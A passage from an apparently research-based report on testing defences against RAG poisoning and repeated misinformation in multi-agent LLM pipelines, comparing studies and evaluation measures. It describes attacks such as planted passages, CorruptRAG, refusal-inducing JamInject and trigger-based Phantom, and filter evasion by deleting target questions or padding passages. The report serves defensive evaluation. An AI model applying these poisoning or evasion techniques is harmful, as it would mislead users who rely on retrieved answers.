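Yan and colleagues recommend labelling first-hand evidence separately from relayed claims, although they did not test this. In the turnip story, these labels would show that the whole discussion of the last move rests on two accounts, Hannah's and Lucas's. A careful group would then answer "unsure" instead of following the more popular account. The label would not expose Hannah, because she was a witness. Software should also count the sources, because in the GraphEcho experiment most of the repetition effect remained even when models were shown the source identifiers.

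Adding reviewers with no evidence of their own has a similar effect. Three such observers read the transcripts of deceptive discussions. They were more cautious than the participants, reaching a false majority in 18 runs compared with 51, but they were no better at finding the truth, reaching a correct majority in 32 runs compared with 31.

Having agents vote before discussion protects against conformity and adds almost no work. It does not prevent errors from shared training or shared evidence, since JuryProbe's judges and the analysts of the misleading feeds made such errors even though they voted separately. Early votes are also nearly useless when each agent holds only part of the evidence. Before the agents in the object stories exchanged testimony, more than three-quarters of their votes were "unknown", and no group had a correct majority. A sensible compromise, which none of these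 studies tested, is to let agents share documents and observations first but withhold their conclusions until every agent has voted.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, replace the vote with a comparison of the agents' reasoning. Their system, AgentAuditor, works in four steps:

1. It splits each agent's answer into single steps of reasoning.
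2. It merges steps with similar meanings into a tree, so that agents share a branch until their reasoning diverges.
3. At each split, a model compares the next few steps on both sides for factual accuracy, logic and compliance with the question, and picks a branch.
4. If the choice is unclear, the system keeps several branches and compares the complete answers at the end.

Ten agents that repeat one argument therefore occupy one branch. The researchers also trained the comparing model on past cases where the majority was wrong and a minority was right, to teach it to disregard popularity.

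AgentAuditor was on average 2.7 to 3.6 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote on four sets of mathematics and general-knowledge questions, across five ways of organising the agents. It was 1.5 to 2.2 points more accurate than a judge that read the full answers, and used about 45% fewer tokens. On school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, it chose the correct answer 65% of the time. It kept the correct answer in 97% of cases where the majority was right.

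On competition problems with a correct minority, AgentAuditor scored 82% and the judge 73%. Those percentages match 9 and 8 out of 11, so the difference may be a single problem. All the models were small. Mathematics also suits the method because a reader can check each step. If two agents disagree about whether an event happened, their reasoning may diverge where they cite different reports, and the auditor needs the sources to decide between them. AgentAuditor also has nothing to compare when every agent makes the same mistake, so a unanimous panel still needs the source checks that JuryProbe provides.

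## Testing whether a defence works

A defence can fail by letting false claims through, by blocking true ones, or by replacing one wrong answer with another. To catch all of these, a tester has to run the same questions with and without the defence, and with and without an attack:

1. State what the attacker can do.
2. Build true and false claims of the same form, with the same numbers of reports, copies and outlets.
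3. Run the undefended pipeline on them, with and without planted reports.
4. Add the defence and change nothing else.
5. Compare the two answers to each question.
6. Change the attack to suit the defence, and repeat steps 3 to 5.

For the Truth Social claim, the first step might be to specify an attacker who controls 20 websites, can publish 50 articles and can read the pipeline's answers, but cannot edit other outlets' pages. Published tests assume different attackers. Tan and colleagues assume one who knows the search model but nothing about the language model. The attacker in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* also knows how the filter works, including its thresholds, and can find out whether a document passed it. A good result against the weaker attacker is little evidence that a defence would stop the stronger one.

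The second step separates the effect of falsehood from the effect of repetition. In the simulated news stream of Metales and colleagues, every copied lie had ten copies, while half the true claims had only one source. This plausibly resembles a propaganda campaign, but a judge that only counts reports will do badly on it. A matched set measures how the judge responds to repetition, and a realistic mix then estimates how much damage that response does.

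### What each measure hides

| Measure | What it records | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Targeted questions that get the attacker's answer | Refusals and other wrong answers |
| Accuracy on clean questions | Correct answers when nothing is planted | Weakness under attack |
| False claims accepted | Share of false claims the judge believes | How common false claims are in use |
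| True claims accepted | Share of true claims the judge believes | Losses in one group, such as single-source claims |
| Abstention rate | Questions the system declines to answer | Whether the evidence was good enough to answer |
| Calibration | Whether claims rated 80% likely are true 80% of the time | Inability to tell true claims from false ones |
| Brier score | Average squared gap between stated probability and outcome | How easy the mix of claims makes a low score |

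A system that answers "I don't know" to every question never gives the attacker's answer, so its attack success rate is 0%, and it accepts no false claims. Only its accuracy of 0% and abstention rate of 100% show that it is useless. Tan and colleagues exclude such systems by looking for the lowest attack success rate among systems that keep a minimum accuracy that the user chooses. A builder should set that minimum before seeing any results.

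Lee and Kim sort every answer into four groups: correct, the attacker's answer, no answer, and some other wrong answer. In one of their tests, each prompt contained six planted passages, two passages supporting the correct answer, and two filler passages. The table shows two models' answers to 2,982 questions.

| Answer | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 18.9% | 18.4% |
| Attacker's answer | 21.2% | 21.0% |
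| No answer | 36.0% | 19.5% |
| Another wrong answer | 23.8% | 41.0% |

Accuracy and attack success are almost the same for both models, but GPT-OSS-120B gave far more wrong answers, while Qwen more often gave no answer. This matters because a pipeline can send an unanswered question to a person. Part of the difference comes from the test, because some of GPT-OSS-120B's replies ran past the length limit. The scoring also required an exact match, so it marked some correct answers wrong because of their wording. A more lenient rule raised accuracy by 5 to 13 percentage points.

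The same scheme shows that attack success rate understates the harm done by identical passages. On 500 questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave the attacker's answer 4.0% of the time after six identical passages and 22.8% after six reworded ones. But it answered correctly slightly less often after the identical passages (16.4% against 19.2%), because it more often declined to answer or made a different mistake.

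### Why the mix of true and false claims matters

Acceptance rates do not directly give the share of accepted claims that are false, which statisticians call the false discovery rate. If a share *f* of incoming claims is false, and the judge accepts false claims at rate *a* and true ones at rate *b*, then

false discovery rate = *fa* / [*fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*]

In the news stream of 500 true and 171 false claims, phi4 accepted 51% of true claims and 57% of copied lies when shown every report. When shown only one report per chain, it accepted 50% of true claims and 33% of copied lies. The table applies these rates to the stream and to 10,000 claims of which only 1% are false.

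| | Stream: all reports | Stream: one per chain | 1% false: all reports | 1% false: one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 255 | 250 | 5,049 | 4,950 |
| False claims accepted | 97 | 56 | 57 | 33 |
| Share of accepted claims that are false | 28% | 18% | 1.1% | 0.7% |

Metales and colleagues give the second share as 19%, but rounding could explain the difference. About 25% of the incoming claims were false. When phi4 was given every report, the share of false claims among those it accepted was slightly higher than if it had accepted every claim unread.

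In the stream, the filter stops 41 false claims and loses 5 true ones. When only 1% of incoming claims are false, it stops 24 false claims and loses 99 true ones, although its acceptance rates are the same. If losing a true claim is as bad as accepting a false one, the filter does more good than harm only when more than 4% of incoming claims are false. That threshold is uncertain because it depends on a very small loss of true claims. Before rounding, the loss was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 2.6, which puts the threshold anywhere from about 2% to 10%. A builder therefore needs to estimate how many of the pipeline's incoming claims are false and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

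Probability scores also depend on the mix of true and false claims. If 99% of claims are true, a system that answers 0.99 to every claim is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.0099, even though it cannot tell true claims from false ones. On the stream, the best constant answer would be 0.745, with a Brier score of 0.19. A tester should compare a system's Brier score with that of the best constant answer on the same claims, and check calibration separately for claims with many copies. To judge an added instruction, the tester should compare the same model's scores with and without it, as in the paired gain of Shao and colleagues.

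### Prevented and introduced errors

*Prevented is Not Protected* records four answers to each question, using clean and poisoned search results, each with the defence off and on. The passages, the model and the settings stay fixed. The main tests used Llama-3-8B, with 100 questions from HotpotQA and 100 from a set of Google queries. One defence was TrustRAG, which removes clusters of similar passages and then has the model use its own knowledge to resolve any remaining conflicts.

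With one planted passage, 60 of the 100 undefended HotpotQA answers contained the attacker's answer. TrustRAG removed it from 20 of them but added it to 20 others, so the total stayed at 60. A version of RobustRAG's keyword method removed it from 15 and added it to 15. TrustRAG did much better with five planted passages, removing it from 65 answers and adding it to one, which cut the total from 96 to 32.

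A common summary measure would have hidden the problem. It subtracts how often the attacker's answer appears with clean search results from how often it appears with poisoned ones, to isolate the effect of the attack, and then compares this effect with and without the defence. By this measure, TrustRAG reduced the effect of one planted passage by 12 percentage points. However, the rate under attack did not fall, and the whole reduction came from clean search results, where the attacker's answer appeared 12 points more often with the defence on.

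These counts are based only on whether an answer contains the attacker's words, so "Some sites claim that Zelensky banned Truth Social, but this is false" would count as a success for the attacker. The researchers read all 40 HotpotQA answers that had changed and found that 16 of the 20 preventions were genuine, but only 6 of the 20 introductions were. In the other 14, the defended answer mentioned the false claim while questioning or rejecting it. The researchers then had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, judge whether each answer endorsed the attacker's claim.

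| Answers out of 100, one planted passage | HotpotQA: contains it | HotpotQA: endorses it | Google queries: contains it | Google queries: endorses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 60 | 35 | 64 | 42 |
| TrustRAG | 60 | 11 | 46 | 7 |
| Prompt urging caution about unreliable evidence | 72 | 61 | 70 | 55 |

The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. On Google queries, the keyword method did slightly better than TrustRAG when the researchers counted words (42 against 46) but clearly worse when the judge looked for endorsement (20 against 7). The judge was unsure about 10 of TrustRAG's HotpotQA answers, but even if all 10 endorsed the false claim, TrustRAG's total would be 21, still well below 35.

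On HotpotQA, the cautionary prompt worsened both measures, nearly doubling the number of endorsements. Such prompts are easy to add and sound sensible, so builders are likely to use them without testing. The study adapted the published defences to run on shared passages, so its exact rates may not hold for the original software, but the case for recording both prevented and introduced errors does not depend on those rates.

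### Controls

A defence can appear to work, or appear harmless, for reasons unrelated to how it counts sources. Each control removes one such explanation.

| Control | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|
| Prompts of equal length | Crediting a defence for an effect of shorter or longer prompts |
| The same claim in different wordings | Taking a response to wording for a response to evidence |
| One outlet against several | Taking a response to outlet names for a response to repetition |
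| True claims with a single source | Missing the true stories that a demand for confirmation blocks |
| Genuinely independent reports | Missing a defence that discounts real confirmation |
| Planted passages removed again | Blaming the attack for an error the model makes anyway |

Showing one report per chain also shortens the prompt, which could itself change how often a model accepts lies. Metales and colleagues did not control for length in their news stream, but their separate test with padded prompts suggests that it matters little. Padding hardly affected phi4 and Gemini Flash. It made Llama 3.2 less accepting, so a shorter prompt should have raised Llama's acceptance of lies, but acceptance fell when Llama saw one report per chain.

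The same team varied the share of true claims that had only one source from 20% to 80%. A rule requiring two chains accepted 80% of true claims when the single-source share was 20%, but only 22% when it was 80%. Showing phi4 one report per chain reduced acceptance of true claims by only 1.0 and 2.6 percentage points, respectively. The two methods would have looked much more alike on a test set containing only widely reported events.

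Independent reports matter in a test because a detector can merge them by mistake. When the researchers raised the simulated rate of wrong merges from 5% to 30%, phi4's acceptance of true claims fell from 0.49 to 0.42, while its acceptance of copied lies stayed at 0.33. A test with only copied lies would have shown no difference between the two error rates.

The last control in the table comes from *Prevented is Not Protected*. The tester deletes the planted passages, leaves the others in order and asks the question again. If the false answer remains, the attack did not cause it. The study also tested for false answers that appear only when the model combines a planted passage with a genuine one. A filter that checks passages one at a time may accept both.

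### Evidence that separates one system from another

Very different systems can look the same when tested on easy evidence. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) at the University of Waterloo gave six models health questions with one document at a time. Expert assessors had already classed the documents as helpful or harmful. A second model judged whether each answer took the medically correct side. The table shows results for three of the models on 27 general health questions, worded so that the user already leaned towards the correct answer.

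| Document shown | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 85.2% | 70.4% |
| Helpful | 97.4% | 96.9% | 96.5% |
| Harmful | 50.9% | 47.4% | 32.0% |

The models score within one percentage point of each other when given a helpful document, because it supplies the answer and leaves them little to get wrong. When the document is harmful, their scores differ by up to 19 points, and all of them do much worse than with no document. Someone who looked only at the helpful-document results might pick the cheapest model and not discover the difference until after an attack.

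The size of the gap also depends on how the user words the question. When the questions were neutral, accuracy with harmful documents was 37.7% for GPT-4.1, 43.4% for GPT-5 and 36.0% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the models were closer together and GPT-5 now scored highest. A test should include neutral and leading versions of each question.

*Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence* (Amirshahi, 2026), a master's thesis, adds a second study with five models and two sets of claims, one scientific and one drawn from news rumours. The models often reversed their verdict when the evidence took the opposite side. The thesis also reports that a single helpful document among adversarial ones made the health answers much more accurate. The share of good evidence in a test can therefore change the result as much as the choice of defence. Testers should report results separately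 for questions with plenty of good evidence, little and none.

### Letting the attacker adapt

A test against a fixed attack measures how well the defence handles an attacker who doesn't know about it. An adaptive test lets the attacker respond to the defence within the stated limits. For repeated testimony, the obvious responses are to send more copies, reword them, add invented details, or spread the same lie through separate outlets. Each response tests a different part of the defence.

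Testers should make these changes one at a time to find the weak point, then combine them and report the worst result. A changed passage counts as a success for the attacker only if the search still returns it, it still supports the false claim, and it gets past the defence. The builder must set the defence's thresholds before the test, using separate questions.

*Ranking Is Not Deciding* shows how much one change to the planted passages can affect a defence's results. The software released with the PoisonedRAG attack puts the target question at the start of every planted passage, and a filter can learn to detect it. The researchers deleted the question and changed nothing else. The search still returned 93% of the passages, but the share that RAGuard missed rose from 19% to 76%. At least 8 of the 21 published evaluations they surveyed had used passages containing the question. Another 5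 had used passages that stood out because of their length or repetition.

They also found that a filter can rank passages well and still miss most of the planted ones. On medical questions, they padded the planted passages to a normal length. Their own filter still ranked passages well, with an AUC of 0.953, but it missed 98.6% of the planted ones because their scores had dropped below its threshold. With a new threshold that flagged 5% of genuine passages, it would have missed 32%. AUC does not measure performance at a particular threshold, so testers also need the miss rate and the false-alarm rate at the threshold in use. Twelve of the 21 evaluations did not report that false-alarm rate.

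Simply adding more planted passages of the same kind can defeat a defence. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, a detector based on search scores stopped 59 of 60 false answers when one passage was planted, but none when five were. The five passages made up most or all of what the model read, leaving little genuine text for them to stand out from.

Developers who do test their own defences this way often get discouraging results. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a three-layer defence and reports that one layer failed against the mildest adaptive attacker its developers could construct. The filter built for *Ranking Is Not Deciding* let through 97.7% of planted passages from an attacker who could make up to 500 attempts per document and learned only whether each attempt had passed. The paper therefore does not claim that the filter is a defence.

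### What happened when defences met many attacks

In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) ran 13 attacks against seven defences. Seven of the attacks are meant to make the system give an answer the attacker chose, and six are meant to make it refuse to answer. For each type of attack, GPT-4o-mini answered 100 targeted questions using five retrieved passages. The table shows accuracy, then attack success rate, for four attacks on Google queries.

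| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | InstructRAG | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 0.27 / 0.62 | 0.27 / 0.60 | 0.39 / 0.57 | 0.43 / 0.31 | 0.68 / 0.05 |
| CorruptRAG, which presents the correct answer as outdated | 0.04 / 0.88 | 0.04 / 0.89 | 0.37 / 0.62 | 0.46 / 0.26 | 0.70 / 0.04 |
| JamInject, which tells the model to refuse | 0.15 / 0.85 | 0.15 / 0.85 | 0.79 / 0.07 | 0.42 / 0.53 | 0.75 / 0.01 |
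| Phantom, which makes it refuse when a trigger phrase appears | 0.99 / 0.00 | 0.96 / 0.04 | 0.98 / 0.00 | 0.84 / 0.14 | 0.82 / 0.00 |

The perplexity filter did almost nothing. InstructRAG, which has the model work through noisy passages, resisted refusal attacks far better than false-answer attacks. Refusal attacks succeeded between 11% and 53% of the time against RobustRAG. RobustRAG did better than InstructRAG against all seven false-answer attacks but worse against all six refusal attacks, so which defence looks better depends on the type of attack tested.

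TrustRAG did best overall, but it lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points under Phantom, an attack that had no effect on the undefended system. RobustRAG produced refusals under the same attack, and these counted as successful attacks because refusal was the attacker's goal. The system that refuses everything would score 0% on the first two rows and 100% on the last two.

*Ranking Is Not Deciding* later tested ten defences against four families of attack, on general, medical, financial and legal documents. TrustRAG looks less secure in these results than in the table. Deleting the target question from the planted passages raised the miss rate of TrustRAG's first filter from 0% to only 7%, but padding the medical passages with meaningless text raised it from 0% to 83%. This test covers only the first of TrustRAG's two stages, so the second may still catch some of the passages that the first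 misses.

For the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues also added more texts with the correct answer to the collection. PoisonedRAG's success rate against the undefended system fell from 62% to 11%, and to 3% when they added even more. CorruptRAG's fell from 88% to 50% and then to 20%. Adding good documents is therefore a defence where such documents exist, and a test on well-covered questions will overstate how well any other defence works on obscure ones.

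### Reading the numbers

Because the same questions run with and without the defence, the evidence for its effect comes from the answers that change. Suppose a defence reduces false answers from 60 to 50 out of 100. If it prevented 15 false answers and introduced 5, 20 flips of a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. If it prevented 45 and introduced 35, 80 flips would do so about 31% of the time, and the improvement could easily be chance. The totals are the same in both cases, so readers also need to know how many false answers the defence prevented and how many it introduced.

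This calculation is called McNemar's exact test. Metales and colleagues used it for 112 comparisons. Even if nothing had any effect, one would expect five or six of these to pass the usual 5% threshold, so they applied Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. An auditor who tries many prompts and reports the best one needs to apply a similar correction or retest that prompt on new questions.

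The unit of evidence is normally the claim or question, however many times the model answers it. The Waterloo study used 175 harmful documents on 27 general health questions. GPT-4.1's accuracy was 50.9%, with a 95% interval of about 7 percentage points either side, which is the width expected from 175 independent answers. But answers to the same question are all affected by its difficulty and by any tendency the model already has to answer it one way. If those answers had a correlation of 0.5, the 175 answers would count as about 47 independent ones under the formula for dependent reports, and the margin would be 14 points. The 19-point gap between two models would then be much less certain than it looks.

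Resampling whole questions avoids this mistake. The software draws questions at random with replacement, keeps all the answers to each question together, and recalculates the difference between the two systems. It repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* does this with 40 questions, each run five times. The runs saw almost the same passages, so an interval based on the spread between runs would have overstated the precision of a 40-question test.

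Small samples are most misleading when they show no errors. Metales and colleagues first tested their entity check on 11 independent reports and found no false alarms, but the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate ran from 0 to 26%. They then labelled a larger set and found one false alarm in 100 reports, which gave an interval from 0 to 5%. Lowering the upper limit to 1% would take about 380 reports with no false alarms. That effort is worthwhile for a pipeline that handles thousands of true claims a day.

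All of these results go out of date when the system changes. When Zhang and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG, its success rate was well below the over 90% reported in the original paper. They attribute this to the change of model, since Google's PaLM 2, used in the original tests, is no longer available. A builder should rerun the test whenever the model, prompt, search index or detector changes. It helps to save the questions, retrieved passages and every answer, so that the answers can be rescored if the scoring rule changes, even if the provider has withdrawn the model.
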